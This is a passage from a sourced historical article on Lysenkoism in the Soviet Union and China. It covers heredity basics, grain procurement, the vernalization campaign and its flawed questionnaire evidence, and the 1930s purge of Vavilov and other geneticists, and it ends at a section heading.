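# State-enforced pseudoscientific agronomy in the Soviet Union and Maoist China

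## Farming, heredity and central planning before the campaigns

From the 1930s to the 1960s the Soviet government, and for a shorter time the Chinese one, made farms adopt growing methods that plant scientists had never properly tested or had already found inadequate. The best-known figure is Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family who rose in the 1930s by promising quick harvests and in 1948 got genetics banned. Historians use the term Lysenkoism for both his doctrine and the political campaign that forced it on Soviet biology and farming. Lysenko called the doctrine Michurinist biology, after Ivan Michurin, a popular fruit breeder. Soviet biologists who objected lost their posts, and the secret police arrested and shot some of them. China adopted the doctrine after 1949 and from 1958 ordered drastic farming methods across the country, shortly before the deadliest famine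 on record.

### Two accounts of heredity

By about 1930 most geneticists agreed that an organism inherits genes, separate units arranged in a fixed order along the chromosomes, the thread-like bodies in each cell's nucleus. A plant gets one set of chromosomes through the pollen and one through the egg cell. Gregor Mendel had used peas in the 1860s to work out the ratios in which traits are inherited, three botanists rediscovered them in 1900, and Thomas Hunt Morgan's group in New York later linked genes to chromosomes by breeding fruit flies. Anyone with a good microscope could check part of this by counting chromosomes. Durum wheat, which is used for pasta, has 28, and bread wheat has 42.

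Breeding a new wheat variety takes years because of how genes are inherited, and no ministry could remove that delay by decree. For example, one wheat may resist a fungus because it carries two copies of a recessive gene, meaning one whose effect shows only when the plant has no other version. If a breeder crosses it with a wheat that yields better but falls ill, every plant in the first generation falls ill. When those plants fertilize themselves, a quarter of their offspring resist the fungus, since each parent cell passes on the recessive version half the time and ½ × ½ = ¼. If the breeder wants five such traits, on five different chromosomes, only one plant in 1,024 will have them all. That plant still carries mixed pairs of many other genes. Each round of self-fertilization halves the number of mixed pairs, so the line needs about six more generations to breed true, followed by field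 trials and slow seed multiplication. *Exploring the nature of science through courage and purpose* (Cohen and Loskutov, 2016) reports that breeding results take several years to see and to be confident of.

New versions of genes arise by mutation, which is random in the sense that needing a useful mutation does not make a plant more likely to get one. Selection, whether by frost or by a breeder, can then only keep or discard variants that already exist.

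The older idea was that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. People associate it with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, though Darwin also accepted a version. On this view, a wheat plant that survives a hard winter passes some of its hardiness to its seed. Two experiments provided strong evidence against the idea. In the 1880s August Weismann cut the tails off mice generation after generation, and their pups were still born with full-length tails. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen's work on beans, published in 1903, was more relevant to farming. He raised pure lines, each descended from a single self-fertilizing plant, so the beans within a line had nearly the same genes. They still differed in size because some had grown in better spots. When he sowed the largest and smallest beans of one line, their offspring had the same average size. Selecting large beans from a mixture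 of lines did produce larger offspring.

Johannsen's result also explains why the older idea looked right to so many practical people. Ordinary peasant wheat is a mixture of types, and when it is sown somewhere cold, frost kills the tender types and leaves the hardy ones. The survivors' seed does better the next winter, so the wheat seems to have been trained to withstand cold. A grower can tell selection from training by repeating the trial with a pure line and growing a plot of the original seed alongside. A grower who does neither will see "training" appear to succeed again and again.

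In the 1920s, some scientists both inside and outside the Soviet Union still believed that acquired traits could be inherited. The physiologist Ivan Pavlov announced in 1923 that mice could inherit conditioned reflexes, though he later withdrew the claim. The belief was losing support among scientists but was still respectable, as Mendelian genetics had largely prevailed in Western biology only by about 1925. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) notes that some biologists outside the Soviet Union still argued for acquired inheritance in the late 1940s. The Soviet case differed because the government took a side in the dispute.

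### Grain without a market

During the civil war that followed the revolution of 1917, the Soviet government took what it called surplus grain from peasants. They responded by sowing less, and by 1921 the sown area was about 35% below its 1916 level. Famine killed around five million people, and Lenin brought back a market in food. By 1928 farming made up roughly 40% of the economy, and Stalin, who was now in charge, planned to pay for heavy industry with grain.

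*The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) describes collectivization as a set of policies: the state abolished individual family farms, organized peasants into large collective ones, restricted trade in food and took quotas of grain directly from the countryside, a practice called procurement. The state used the grain to feed the towns, exported it or kept it in central reserves. In 1928 it published targets for both production and procurement in the First Five-Year Plan. Planners based the production targets mainly on past harvests, geography and the rural labour force, and they set the procurement targets to leave villagers enough food to work. Forced collectivization began in late 1929. By the summer of 1932, during a famine that would kill about seven million people, more than 60% of rural households in the Soviet Union and almost 70% in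 Ukraine lived on collective farms.

Nancy Qian, one of those three economists, explains the logic in Broadstreet's *A Tale of Two Famines*. Procurement was a tax, and planners aimed for a rate of 100% on everything above subsistence. Peasants left with only subsistence however much they grew would have no reason to grow more. So planners set each region's production quota in advance and took the difference between that quota and the region's needs. Villages that fell short went hungry, which made the incentive strong but dangerous. Years of war had left farms producing less than they could, so planners raised the quotas each year, intending to continue until farms reached their limit. They probably could not have found that limit without exceeding it.

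The state took the forecast harvest minus the village's needs, so every tonne of over-forecast came out of the grain the village needed for food, fodder and seed. If a village needed 70 tonnes and the planners forecast a harvest of 100, the state took 30. If the harvest was only 90, the village kept 60, which was 14% less than it needed. A 30% tax on the actual harvest would have taken 27 tonnes and left 63, because the state would have shared the loss.

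Everything therefore depended on F, but nobody in Moscow could see the fields. Farms reported their figures to districts, which reported to provinces. Farm chairmen had reason to underreport in the hope of a lower quota, while district officials who had promised record harvests had reason to exaggerate. The official output data for these years are so exaggerated that Markevich and colleagues had to reconstruct regional harvests, partly from formerly secret procurement ratios and partly from weather and geography, which officials could not easily falsify.

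From 1933 a special network of agencies estimated the "biological yield", a pre-harvest projection that made little allowance for grain lost in cutting and carting. Farms also recorded how much grain reached the barn, in annual reports they drew up long after procurement ended. Historians regard these later figures as more reliable because farms could not use them to plead for a smaller quota.

### Soviet plant science in the 1920s

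The Soviet Union had much better information about which crops grow where, and an unusually good means of getting more. This was largely the work of the botanist Nikolai Vavilov, who took over the old imperial Bureau of Applied Botany after the revolution, turned it into a national institute in 1924, and died in prison in 1943. Vavilov wanted seed from every farming region on earth, since a breeder can select only among genes that somebody has collected. The collection held 301 samples in 1901 (Dzyubenko, 2018, *Vavilov's Collection of Worldwide Crop Genetic Resources in the 21st Century*) and 50,000 by 1924 (Loskutov, 1999, *Vavilov and his Institute*). A branch office in New York had shipped some 20,000 varieties to Russia, and an expedition to Afghanistan soon added about 7,000 samples.

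The test plantings matter at least as much to the later history as the seed. In the autumn of 1923 Vavilov's department began growing the same crops at 25 sites, and by 1927 it was using 115, from near Murmansk in the Arctic to Turkmenistan and from Kaunas to Vladivostok. The programme covered 185 varieties of more than 40 species, mostly pure lines, and every site followed the same instructions. Like Johannsen's experiments with beans, this design separated the effects of heredity from those of environment. Because a pure line has the same genes everywhere, differences in how it grew at two sites had to come from soil and climate, while differences between two varieties at the same site came mainly from the varieties. In 1924 Vavilov added state trials of new and foreign varieties, run by a separate department under the agronomist V. V. Talanov, so that anyone who thought he had a better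 wheat could have it tested over several seasons.

Vavilov's work impressed foreign visitors. William Bateson, the British biologist who named genetics, visited in 1925 and reported in *Nature* that Vavilov employed 350 people, kept some 13,000 forms of wheat and ran twelve outlying stations. Some warmth was natural, since Vavilov had studied under Bateson in London in 1913–14, as Lomonossoff recounts in *A Visit to Vavilov*.

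Leslie Dunn, an American geneticist who toured laboratories in and around Moscow in 1927, gave a more mixed picture in a letter that Cain and Layland (2003) transcribed in *The Situation in Genetics*. He found the largest group of fruit-fly geneticists in Europe, working with home-made equipment and almost no foreign books. Aleksandr Serebrovsky, one of the leading animal geneticists, lived in a single room with his wife and three children. Cain and Layland warn that the tour was rushed and that Dunn sympathized deeply with the Soviet experiment. His scientific judgement was also fallible. The man he ranked first in Moscow, Alexander Gurwitsch, believed that dividing cells give off a radiation that makes other cells divide, and later laboratories mostly failed to find it. Still, Soviet genetics was strong enough to attract Morgan's former students Calvin Bridges and Hermann Muller, who both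 went to work in the Soviet Union.

Conversations at the Commissariat of Agriculture also left Dunn thinking that the country needed machinery, better roads and the application of methods already known elsewhere more urgently than new research.

The state funded the science and expected it to raise harvests. In January 1929, more than 2,000 people attended a national congress of geneticists and breeders in Leningrad. The country's leaders sent telegrams, and newspapers ran headlines about Soviet science coming to the aid of farming. That year the government set up the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences (VASKhNIL) to direct national farm research, and made Vavilov its president. By 1933 the academy had 407 institutions by Loskutov's count, including 111 research institutes and 36 breeding centres. Vavilov admitted in 1935 that the network was too cumbersome for anyone to manage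 satisfactorily.

This work did help feed people, but it took decades. Dzyubenko, who works at the institute and so has some interest in showing its value, writes that 80% of the varieties now grown in Russia have its samples in their pedigree. But collectivization had caused a farm crisis by the end of the 1920s, and, as Borinskaya and colleagues describe, the authorities wanted results fast. Breeders could not deliver them that quickly, but Lysenko said he could, and by 1929 he was promoting chilled seed as a way to raise yields.

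### Soviet agronomy in China

After taking power in 1949, the Chinese Communists modelled grain procurement on the Soviet system, and the Ministry of Agriculture spread Michurinist biology through translations and visiting Soviet lecturers. The geneticist C. C. Li, who had translated Lysenko's main book on heredity into Chinese, left Beijing in March 1950. *In memory of Prof. C. C. Li* quotes him as seeing no choice but to declare loyalty to Lysenkoism or escape. In 1952 the Party gave Michurinism a monopoly and banned Mendelian genetics from teaching, research and publication. It believed that Michurinist methods would raise harvests for the coming Five-Year Plan and that Western genetics had no practical use. The ban lasted about four years. By then Soviet and East German biologists were publicly attacking Lysenko's ideas, and Chinese leaders had grown uneasy about relying so heavily on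 Soviet experts. In August 1956 geneticists and Michurinists met at a symposium in Qingdao. *The influence of Lysenkoism on China's genetics* (Long, 1993) traces the symposium to Mao Zedong's prompting. An account in the Maize Genetics Cooperation Newsletter (2012) says the meeting played an important part in the policy of letting "a hundred schools contend", and that the leader of the Chinese Lysenkoists stayed away. Afterwards the two schools had equal standing, and the Party promised to leave scientific disputes to scientists, but the promise did not cover its instructions to farms on what to sow.

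### One farm, two ways to fail

A farm director in a cold district might have 100 hectares and orders to deliver more wheat. The tonnes he delivers are his **target**, the quantity that a planner (or an AI system) is trying to raise. His **world model** is the set of beliefs he uses to predict what his actions will do, such as how much frost wheat can stand, how much grain the village needs until the next harvest, and whether seed from plants that survived the winter will be hardier. **Error correction** means the trials, criticism and independent reports by which people find false beliefs and drop them. On this farm, it could be as simple as planting one hectare of the "toughened" seed beside one hectare of the old, with somebody weighing the two crops separately and free to report the weights.

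The director could understand his fields perfectly and people would still starve if he shipped some of the 70 tonnes he knows the village needs because only deliveries count. Better agronomy would not help them. He could also want only to feed the village, but wrongly believe that a pure line of wheat can acquire frost tolerance. If he sowed all 100 hectares with it, frost would kill the crop however much he cared about the villagers. A trial would have lost only one hectare.

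The Soviet and Chinese disasters came from both an excessive desire for grain and false beliefs about how to grow it, and people still argue about the causes because the two were mixed. If a ministry dismisses every director who misses his target, the people who weigh the trial crops learn to keep quiet, and a belief that one season would have refuted survives for years. False beliefs can also increase the demand for grain, since a planner who sincerely thinks the harvest has doubled will take far more and still consider himself moderate. Judging the role of each cause depends largely on whether trial results existed before the orders went out, whether they reached anyone with the power to change those orders, and what happened to the people who reported them.

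## Vernalization: an untested technique ordered onto farms, 1929–1936

The Soviet government ordered farms to sow chilled seed in 1931, before anyone had run the trials that four leading specialists had asked for in 1929. Lysenko called the technique *yarovizatsiya*, or vernalization in English. Cold does make some plants flower sooner, which made the campaign harder to argue with than a plain hoax would have been. But nobody had shown that chilling seed increased grain harvests.

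### What cold does to wheat

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn, and it needs a period of cold before it can flower normally. *Contemplation on wheat vernalization* (Milec, Strejčková and Šafář, 2023) explains that this cold requirement keeps a plant sown before winter from forming flowers until spring. Untreated winter wheat sown in late spring produces leaves but little or no grain that year. Spring wheat carries a mutation in one of the genes behind the requirement, so it forms ears without chilling. *Allelic diversity of the Vrn genes and the control of growth habit* adds that some late-ripening spring wheats may still develop faster after cold, though researchers have studied them little.

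According to *The role of seasonal flowering responses in adaptation of grasses*, seed that has soaked up water responds to cold even in total darkness, typically between 0 and 10°C. The effect outlasts the treatment, so a grower can chill the seed artificially instead of relying on winter, then move it somewhere warm and still get early flowers. More cold makes flowering earlier, up to a limit.

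The amount of cold a plant needs depends on its variety. *Copy Number Variation Affecting the Photoperiod-B1 and Vernalization-A1 Genes* reports an experiment in which researchers kept three winter wheats at 7°C for different numbers of weeks, then moved them to a warm greenhouse with long days. Without chilling, the variety Claire flowered about 40 days before Malacca. After four or more weeks of cold, the two flowered at about the same time. One to four weeks of cold had less effect on a third variety, Hereward. A farm therefore needs a schedule for its own wheat, and a single national instruction would leave some seed with too little cold.

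Earlier flowering also does not guarantee a higher yield. In one experiment, wheat kept at 5°C for 30 days flowered with only eight leaves, of which four or five would typically have begun to form by germination. An early crop has an advantage where drought or frost would damage a slower one. Elsewhere, it may have had less time to grow the leaves that feed the grain.

The treatment also lasts for only one generation. Chilled winter wheat passes on the same genes as unchilled winter wheat, so the farm has to chill the seed again the next year. Lysenko came to believe that vernalization caused heritable changes, but Borinskaya and colleagues point out that geneticists already knew this was false.

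### What Lysenko added

Lysenko arrived at a new breeding station in Ganja, Azerbaijan, in 1925 to find legumes that could grow through the mild winter. Cotton took the irrigation water in summer, so a winter crop would use water that otherwise went unused. He sowed several kinds of pea before winter, and a variety called Victoria, which nobody considered early, ripened first. According to Zhivotovsky (2014), in *Неизвестный Лысенко* ("The Unknown Lysenko"), Lysenko concluded that Victoria needed more cold than the other peas but developed faster after getting it, and a winter in the ground supplied that cold. Lysenko's supervisor at the station, Nikolai Derevitskii, was a prominent specialist in agricultural statistics, a subject that Lysenko later rejected.

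Before Lysenko, John Klippart in the United States and Efim Grachev in Russia had studied chilling in the 19th century, and Gustav Gassner had studied it in Germany in the early 20th. None of this work had shown an increase in yields.

Zhivotovsky, whose book is a defence of Lysenko, argues that Gassner thought the seedling or young plant needed the cold, while Lysenko showed that the treatment worked on seed that had barely begun to sprout. That would be an important step for farming, since a farm with a cold barn can chill a heap of seed but not a field of young plants. But Zhivotovsky also quotes the plant scientist R. O. Whyte, who wrote in 1948 that Gassner had been one of the first to expose seeds to low temperatures. Whyte made the more modest claim, which is probably right, that Lysenko and his colleagues had revived interest in the subject.

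Lysenko also proposed a general theory that a plant passes through stages in a fixed order and needs particular conditions at each, first of temperature and then of light. He distinguished development, the progress from one stage to the next, from growth, the build-up of plant matter. This useful distinction should have made him more careful about promising larger grain harvests, because a plant can develop faster and grow less.

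A passage in Zhivotovsky's defence counts against the farm campaign. He writes that spring cereals need much less cold than winter cereals, and that ordinary early sowing fully meets this need. If so, chilling spring wheat in a barn mostly gave it cold that the soil would have supplied anyway.

### From one field to a decree

Lysenko and his colleague D. A. Dolgushin presented their work at the Leningrad congress of January 1929. Specialists showed no great interest and made some criticisms, according to Glazko and Cheshko (2013), in *Август–48. Феномен «пролетарской науки»* ("August 1948: The Phenomenon of 'Proletarian Science'"). The story that caught on with the public, as Burda retells it from popular books in *Revelations in Science*, was that Lysenko's father kept some winter wheat cold and damp, sowed it in spring and got a harvest. Such a harvest can show that chilled winter wheat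 forms ears in its first summer, but not that the method is better than ordinary sowing, because no other wheat was grown beside it for comparison.

Aleksandr Shlikhter, Ukraine's commissar (minister) for agriculture, took up the idea as a remedy for the republic's food problems. He said publicly that Ukrainian farms had suffered heavy losses over two years because frost had killed the winter crops. Glazko and Cheshko argue that he could not have named the real causes of the crisis even if he had wanted to. Vernalization looked like an almost perfect cure for the problem as officially diagnosed, because farms could keep winter wheat seed in the barn until the frosts had passed and sow it in spring. It could not help peasants who had lost their land or their reason to grow more.

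Historians disagree about how much newspapers contributed to this. Valery Soyfer, whom Glazko and Cheshko quote, considers it unique in the history of science that a supposedly major discovery entered the field through three newspaper articles and was then tested by hundreds of collective farmers rather than professional researchers. Lukas Joos disputes the importance of the press. In a chapter that deJong-Lambert and Krementsov (2017) outline in *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*, he argues that newspapers repeated the views of officials at the Ukrainian ministry, who had their own motives for favouring Lysenko. If Joos is right, the people with authority over farms had committed to the technique before the farms reported any results.

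Lysenko probably needed some help from scientists as well as official enthusiasm. The same volume includes Olga Elina's study of the Demchinskys, who had earlier proposed a different cure for Russia's food shortages, growing cereals in beds. Their method was rejected, and Elina uses the contrast to show how far the scientific community helped Lysenko's career.

On 11 November 1929 the newspaper *Sel'skokhoziaistvennaya gazeta* published advice from the plant physiologist Nikolai Maksimov and three breeders, Petr Lisitsyn, Nikolai Tulaikov and Andrei Sapegin. They agreed that vernalization was promising but advised comprehensive testing before farms adopted it widely, a condition the authorities dropped. Borinskaya and colleagues suggest that the scientists' encouragement was partly a response to demands from the authorities.

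Vavilov's network of test sites could have tested the technique by planting plots of chilled and ordinary seed side by side. But in 1931 the authorities ordered farms to start using it at once, which left time to test it over at most two more harvests.

### Vavilov's backing

Vavilov supported Lysenko in these years for reasons that had much more to do with breeding than with farm yields. His institute had collected wheats from all over the world, and many of them flowered at different times when grown in the same place. To cross two plants, a breeder needs live pollen from one when the other is ready to receive it. Chilling gave him a way to make them flower at the same time. It might also get a plant to flower in a climate where it otherwise would not.

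At the International Congress of Genetics in Ithaca, New York, in 1932, Vavilov called Lysenko's work a remarkable discovery that opened enormous new possibilities for plant breeders and plant geneticists. Zhivotovsky quotes this praise as evidence of Lysenko's standing, which it is, but Vavilov could be entirely right about the laboratory method while the farm technique was useless. A breeder needs to chill only a few handfuls of seed, can throw away the ones that rot, and does not mind if the survivors yield poorly, so long as they flower.

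deJong-Lambert and Krementsov draw the same distinction. Vavilov saw a useful aid to crossing, while agricultural officials promoted a way of raising yields in crops from wheat and beans to potatoes and cotton. His praise still helped the officials, since few people outside plant science would have noticed the difference. After the famine of 1932–33, Iakov Iakovlev, the Soviet commissar for agriculture, asked Vavilov to give Lysenko's work full assistance, and Borinskaya and colleagues judge that he did so in good faith.

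Glazko and Cheshko attribute Vavilov and Maksimov's early support for Lysenko partly to political pressure and partly to a feeling among educated Russians that they owed a debt to the people. They also think that Lysenko's early ideas fitted the plant physiology of the day reasonably well. He then looked like a capable man with gaps in his education who had got lucky. Their explanation seems fair, and it makes the specialists' support less foolish than it looks in hindsight. It does not explain why so few of them publicly pressed for the missing trials once the order had gone out, though fear may be part of the reason.

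### Chilling seed by the tonne

A laboratory can vernalize a dish of wet seed in a refrigerator, but a collective farm had to use a barn and shovels. At a typical sowing rate of around 120 kilograms per hectare, a farm sowing 100 hectares of wheat had to treat about 12 tonnes of seed.

Workers first had to wet the grain enough to start it growing but not enough for the sprouts to grow long. Then they had to keep it cold and damp for days or weeks, depending on the variety. Seed gives off heat as it starts to grow, and a deep heap holds that heat in, so somebody had to keep turning the grain. If the heap got too warm, the seed sprouted or went mouldy, and if it dried out or froze, the treatment stalled. Finally, the farm had to sow the swollen seed while it was still alive and the field was fit for sowing, so a week of rain at the wrong moment could ruin the whole batch.

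Shovels and seed drills break the soft sprouts of vernalized seed, and the broken seeds never come up. Borinskaya and colleagues write that by 1935 vernalization had proved unrealistically laborious, or even harmful, because it reduced germination. Burda adds that the damage required farms to sow twice as much seed, and that the treatment raised the risk of covered smut, a fungus whose spores sit on the outside of the grain, infect the young plant and later replace the new kernels with more spores. Keeping damp grain in a common heap helps the infection start.

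The extra seed could easily outweigh any gain. If a farm doubled its sowing rate from 120 to 240 kilograms per hectare, each hectare had to yield another 120 kilograms just to replace the extra edible grain sown. In a country that had just been through a famine, that grain was worth more in spring than after the harvest.

### Questionnaires and control plots

Lysenko's evidence that the technique worked came largely from questionnaires. His institute sent forms to collective farms, where people recorded the yields of their vernalized and ordinary fields. This produced many figures quickly, but they would probably have shown a gain even if chilling did nothing.

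Suppose a farm's good land yields 900 kilograms per hectare and its poor land 700, whether or not the seed has been chilled. The chairman has orders to try vernalization and wants it to succeed, so he plants the chilled seed on the good land and gives the work to his best team. He truthfully reports that the vernalized field yielded 200 kilograms more per hectare, but his form records this as an effect of the seed when it came from the soil. Comparing this year's chilled crop with last year's ordinary one is no more reliable, because the weather has also changed.

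Missing replies distort the figures further. Suppose 100 farms try the technique, and half gain 100 kilograms per hectare while the other half lose 100, so the true average gain is zero. If every farm that gained returns the form but only half of those that lost do, the 75 replies show an average gain of 33 kilograms per hectare. The worst failures could be missing entirely, because a farm whose seed rotted in the barn might have sown ordinary seed instead and had no vernalized field to report on.

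Collecting more questionnaires does not correct these problems. A larger sample evens out random errors, which are as likely to raise a figure as to lower it. But when chairmen everywhere choose the better field, 10,000 forms contain the same bias as the first ten, and the larger sample only makes the average look more certain.

A controlled trial deals with these problems by growing chilled and unchilled seed of the same variety side by side. Both plots get the same soil, sowing date and care, so a dry summer or a poor field affects both. The researchers decide in advance which plots to include, and they report the failures along with the successes. They repeat the comparison over several seasons, because a treatment that speeds up ripening might look excellent in a year of late drought and poor in a wet one.

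The breeder Petr Konstantinov, together with Lisitsyn and the Bulgarian geneticist Doncho Kostov, compared Lysenko's claims with results from several years of variety trials. Lisitsyn was one of the four specialists who had asked for tests in 1929. Burda writes that Konstantinov analysed a large amount of yield data in 1935 and found a gain of only about 4 kilograms per hectare, while Lysenko claimed about 20 times as much. The exact figure deserves some caution because Burda's article is a popular one and cites no specific source for it, though its short reading list includes Zhores Medvedev's history of the Lysenko affair.

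According to Borinskaya and colleagues, Soviet wheat commonly yielded 700 to 800 kilograms per hectare in the 1940s. A gain of 4 kilograms is about half of one percent of that, too little for a farmer to notice and hard to tell apart from ordinary differences between plots. Lysenko's figure would be a gain of about 80 kilograms, or more than a tenth of the crop, well worth having if it were true and cost nothing. But even with that gain, a farm that sowed an extra 120 kilograms of seed would have lost grain overall.

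An average near zero could hide real gains in some places and losses in others. Late-ripening spring wheats may respond to cold, and a crop that ripens a few days early could escape a hot, dry July on the steppe. This is the best case for vernalization as a farm technique, but it supports finding out which varieties and districts benefit and not imposing the technique elsewhere, roughly as the specialists had proposed in 1929.

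The government expanded vernalization despite Konstantinov's analysis, and the vernalized area more than quadrupled in the next two years. Burda gives it as 2.1 million hectares in 1935, 8.9 million in 1937 and 14 million in 1940, when the total cultivated area was 105.4 million. Farms that had been ordered to vernalize had reason to report that they had done so, and nobody could tell from the statistics how well the seed had been chilled, or whether it had been chilled at all.

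### A theorist and a list of enemies

Meanwhile, Lysenko had gained a theorist, Isaak Prezent, a Leningrad philosopher who specialized in Marxist interpretations of biology. Prezent had previously been on the opposing side of the debate over genetics. According to Sheehan (1978), he was among the speakers at a 1930 congress who held that genetics agreed with Marxism and that Lamarckism conflicted with it. As late as 1932, he published a book that criticized Lamarck and accepted a role for chance in heredity.

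Glazko and Cheshko explain the switch mainly by Prezent's career. His position in Leningrad was shaky, his reputation among scientists was poor and his approaches to Vavilov had failed. He needed an ally with standing in the Party. In 1932 he wrote a memorandum proposing to take a group of postgraduates and staff to Lysenko's institute in Odessa. Glazko and Cheshko say he and Lysenko began working together late that year. He moved to Odessa in the autumn of 1934. This sequence may be why historians date the partnership differently. Borinskaya and colleagues say February 1932, while deJong-Lambert and Krementsov say 1934.

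Until then Lysenko's theory had covered only how temperature affects a plant during its life. Prezent helped him extend it to heredity and evolution, and in 1935 the two published a work that attacked genetics and called for a new theory of breeding based on materialist principles. Prezent also presented Lysenko as the heir of Darwin, the Russian botanist Kliment Timiryazev and Michurin, much as propaganda presented Stalin as the heir of Marx, Engels and Lenin. This lineage seems to have been Prezent's idea. Soyfer says that Lysenko had never heard of Darwin before he met Prezent in 1929.

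Yield figures became more dangerous to discuss once Lysenko had tied the seed treatment to a doctrine that he presented as the Marxist one. A failed trial might otherwise have embarrassed only the treatment's inventor, but now a breeder who reported a gain of 4 kilograms was also taking a political position.

In February 1935 Lysenko spoke to a congress of model collective farmers in Moscow and called on peasants to join the vernalization campaign. He apologized for being a poor speaker and said he was only a "vernalizer". Stalin, who was in the audience, called out, "Bravo, Comrade Lysenko, bravo!" By then farms were having trouble with labour and germination, and Lysenko blamed the failures on enemies. Borinskaya and colleagues note that this explanation appealed to Stalin, who would soon have many of Lysenko's critics arrested.

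Blaming enemies also protected the technique from bad results, because Lysenko could attribute good harvests to vernalization and poor ones to sabotage. Suspicion was most likely to fall on whoever had been in charge of the seed, so a farm chairman whose wheat had gone mouldy now had a strong reason to report a good yield on the questionnaire from Odessa.

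## The arrest of Nikolai Vavilov and the purge of Soviet geneticists, 1935–1943

In 1935, many Soviet researchers still grew the same wheat as the farms and could publish their results, which limited the harm done when frightened farm chairmen reported false yields. Over the next eight years, the government dismissed, jailed or killed many of these researchers and put Lysenko in charge of much of the remaining research.

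Between them, these people had several ways of catching a mistake:

- State variety trials and Vavilov's test plantings grew competing seed side by side, often over several seasons.
- Statisticians could work out whether a difference in yield was bigger than luck would produce.
- Breeding stations had to turn a theory of heredity into wheat that farmers could sow, so a bad theory would eventually show up there as years without a good new variety.
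- Journals and meetings let a critic put an awkward figure in front of people who did not want to see it.
- Foreign colleagues and textbooks brought in results from people whom no Soviet ministry could dismiss.

### The academy loses its leaders

The president of VASKhNIL had a lot of influence over what was tested. In 1935 the government replaced Vavilov in that post with Aleksandr Muralov, an agricultural official. Vavilov continued to direct his plant institute in Leningrad and the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Genetics in Moscow.

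In December 1936 VASKhNIL held a week of public debate on genetics. Vavilov, Serebrovsky and the American Hermann Muller defended the concept of the gene, and Lysenko and Prezent attacked it. Muller compared the choice to one between medicine and witchcraft. It was still a real debate, since both sides spoke and the academy published the record, but it could restrain farm policy only if officials acted on the outcome. Konstantinov's figures showing poor results from vernalization were already a year old, yet the area sown with vernalized seed kept growing.

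In April 1937 Lysenko complained to the academy's presidium that its leaders gave his work little support and that he had been forced to ask for help. Soon afterwards the state shot Muralov and his deputies, A. S. Bondarenko and the breeder G. K. Meister. Borinskaya and colleagues report that 12 of the academy's 52 academicians were shot on false charges between 1936 and 1938.

In 1938 Lysenko became president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences, which directed the testing of farming methods, and his own methods were the ones that most needed testing. Most of the plots and stations were still there, but a station director who wanted to compare chilled seed with ordinary seed now answered to an academy run by the man who promoted chilling.

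### An empty chair in Edinburgh

Vavilov had hoped to bring the Seventh International Genetics Congress to the Soviet Union, but it met in Edinburgh in August 1939. He had been elected its chairman. According to Indiana University Libraries, a large Soviet delegation had planned to present some fifty papers, but the government forbade it to attend, and the organizers left an empty chair for Vavilov on the podium. Time reported that week that the Russians had stayed away "for political reasons best known to the Soviet Government".

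The loss ran in both directions. Foreign geneticists could not question Soviet scientists about Lysenko's results, and Soviet scientists had to learn at second hand what everyone else had found. At a conference in Moscow that October, Vavilov was describing the programme of the congress he had missed. Three of the Moscow speeches, by Vavilov, Lysenko and Polyakov (1940), in *Genetics in the Soviet Union*, came out in English the following summer. Vavilov complained in his that Soviet students were learning genetics from a translation of the 1932 edition of an American textbook. Its 1939 edition was practically a new book. (One of its two authors was Leslie Dunn, who had toured the Moscow laboratories in 1927.)

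He also told his audience about hybrid maize. American farmers had sown more than 15 million acres of it in 1938, and the US Department of Agriculture credited it with an extra two and a half million tons of grain. That is about 400 kilograms per hectare, or roughly a hundred times the gain that Konstantinov had reportedly found for vernalization, though the comparison is loose because the crops and countries differ. A Soviet official looking for a quick way to raise harvests had good reason to be interested in hybrid maize, which came from the science that Lysenko wanted to discard.

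### The conference of October 1939

The editors of *Under the Banner of Marxism*, a leading Soviet philosophical journal, had called the Moscow conference, and 53 scientists spoke over eight days. Vavilov's most serious charge was that the Commissariat of Agriculture, on Lysenko's advice, had required every breeding station to change its methods radically, although no experimental data showed a need for it.

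The change ignored what Johannsen had shown with his beans. Lysenko denied that breeders needed to separate inherited differences from those caused by growing conditions, and held that good cultivation could improve what a plant passed on. A breeding station that works on that assumption can keep operating, but it gets much worse at telling which varieties are inherently better and which merely grew in better conditions.

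Vavilov had also seen stations switch from crossing plants to grafting, which Lysenko's school thought could combine the heredity of two varieties. At the Polar Station only the potato department still made crosses. Experiments had shown that the cells of two grafted plants keep their own heredity even where the tissues grow into each other. Vavilov admitted that grafting was tempting, because it spared the staff long calculations and generations of observation.

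Lysenko kept interrupting to ask who had proposed this, and where. Vavilov could not point to an instruction. He answered that it was "obviously, under your influence", and added that he would be glad to learn he had misunderstood. The exchange shows a practical difficulty for critics, who could object to a commissariat order by name but had no document to challenge when young researchers acted on guesses about what the academy's president wanted.

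Lysenko's best argument was about deadlines. On 6 January 1939 the authorities had told the academy and the commissariat to produce a frost-hardy winter rye within two to three years and a winter wheat for parts of Siberia within three to five. Lysenko said that he would be held responsible if the academy and the commissariat failed, and that he would gladly accept the Mendelians' help if they could give even a hint of how to do it. Geneticists had earlier promised new varieties in four to five years, which was already ambitious. Lysenko had promised them in two to three, the same period as the deadline for the rye, so geneticists who gave honest estimates of how long breeding takes had little to offer him.

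Lysenko also made one good scientific point. Breeding stations issued "elite" seed of established varieties every year, and he said nobody had checked whether it yielded more than ordinary good seed of the same variety. Geneticists thought the comparison was pointless for pure lines. But seed can differ in health and purity as well as in its genes, and a few side-by-side plots could have tested the elite seed at little expense.

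Lysenko's reasoning about rye was much worse. Rye pollen travels on the wind, so the rules kept seed plots of different varieties a kilometre apart. He cited experiments in which live pollen drifted considerably further, which suggests that a kilometre may not be enough. Yet he concluded that the distance hardly mattered, because the varieties had stayed distinct anyway, and the commissariat cut it to 200 metres. He also mentioned that his own trials had shown no well-founded case of damage, but he had begun them only in the autumn of 1938, so they could have covered one harvest at most.

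Vavilov finished by asking for a second journal, alongside Lysenko's *Vernalization*, that would print critical articles. He also wanted translations of the best foreign books, more meetings open to different points of view, and support for experiments by people who disagreed with one another. He said breeders should adopt only methods that had passed an exact test. Most of this had been normal practice in Soviet plant science ten years earlier.

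The philosopher Mark Mitin, who assessed the conference for its organizers, criticized Vavilov for keeping his theory too far from practical work, and Lysenko's followers for dogmatism and exaggerated claims. The American editors who published the translations called this a "most balanced judgment". They cited the conference in reply to reports that the Soviet government used its authority to curtail scientific disputes. Their issue was dated summer 1940, and the police arrested Vavilov that August.

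### A mathematician checks the peas

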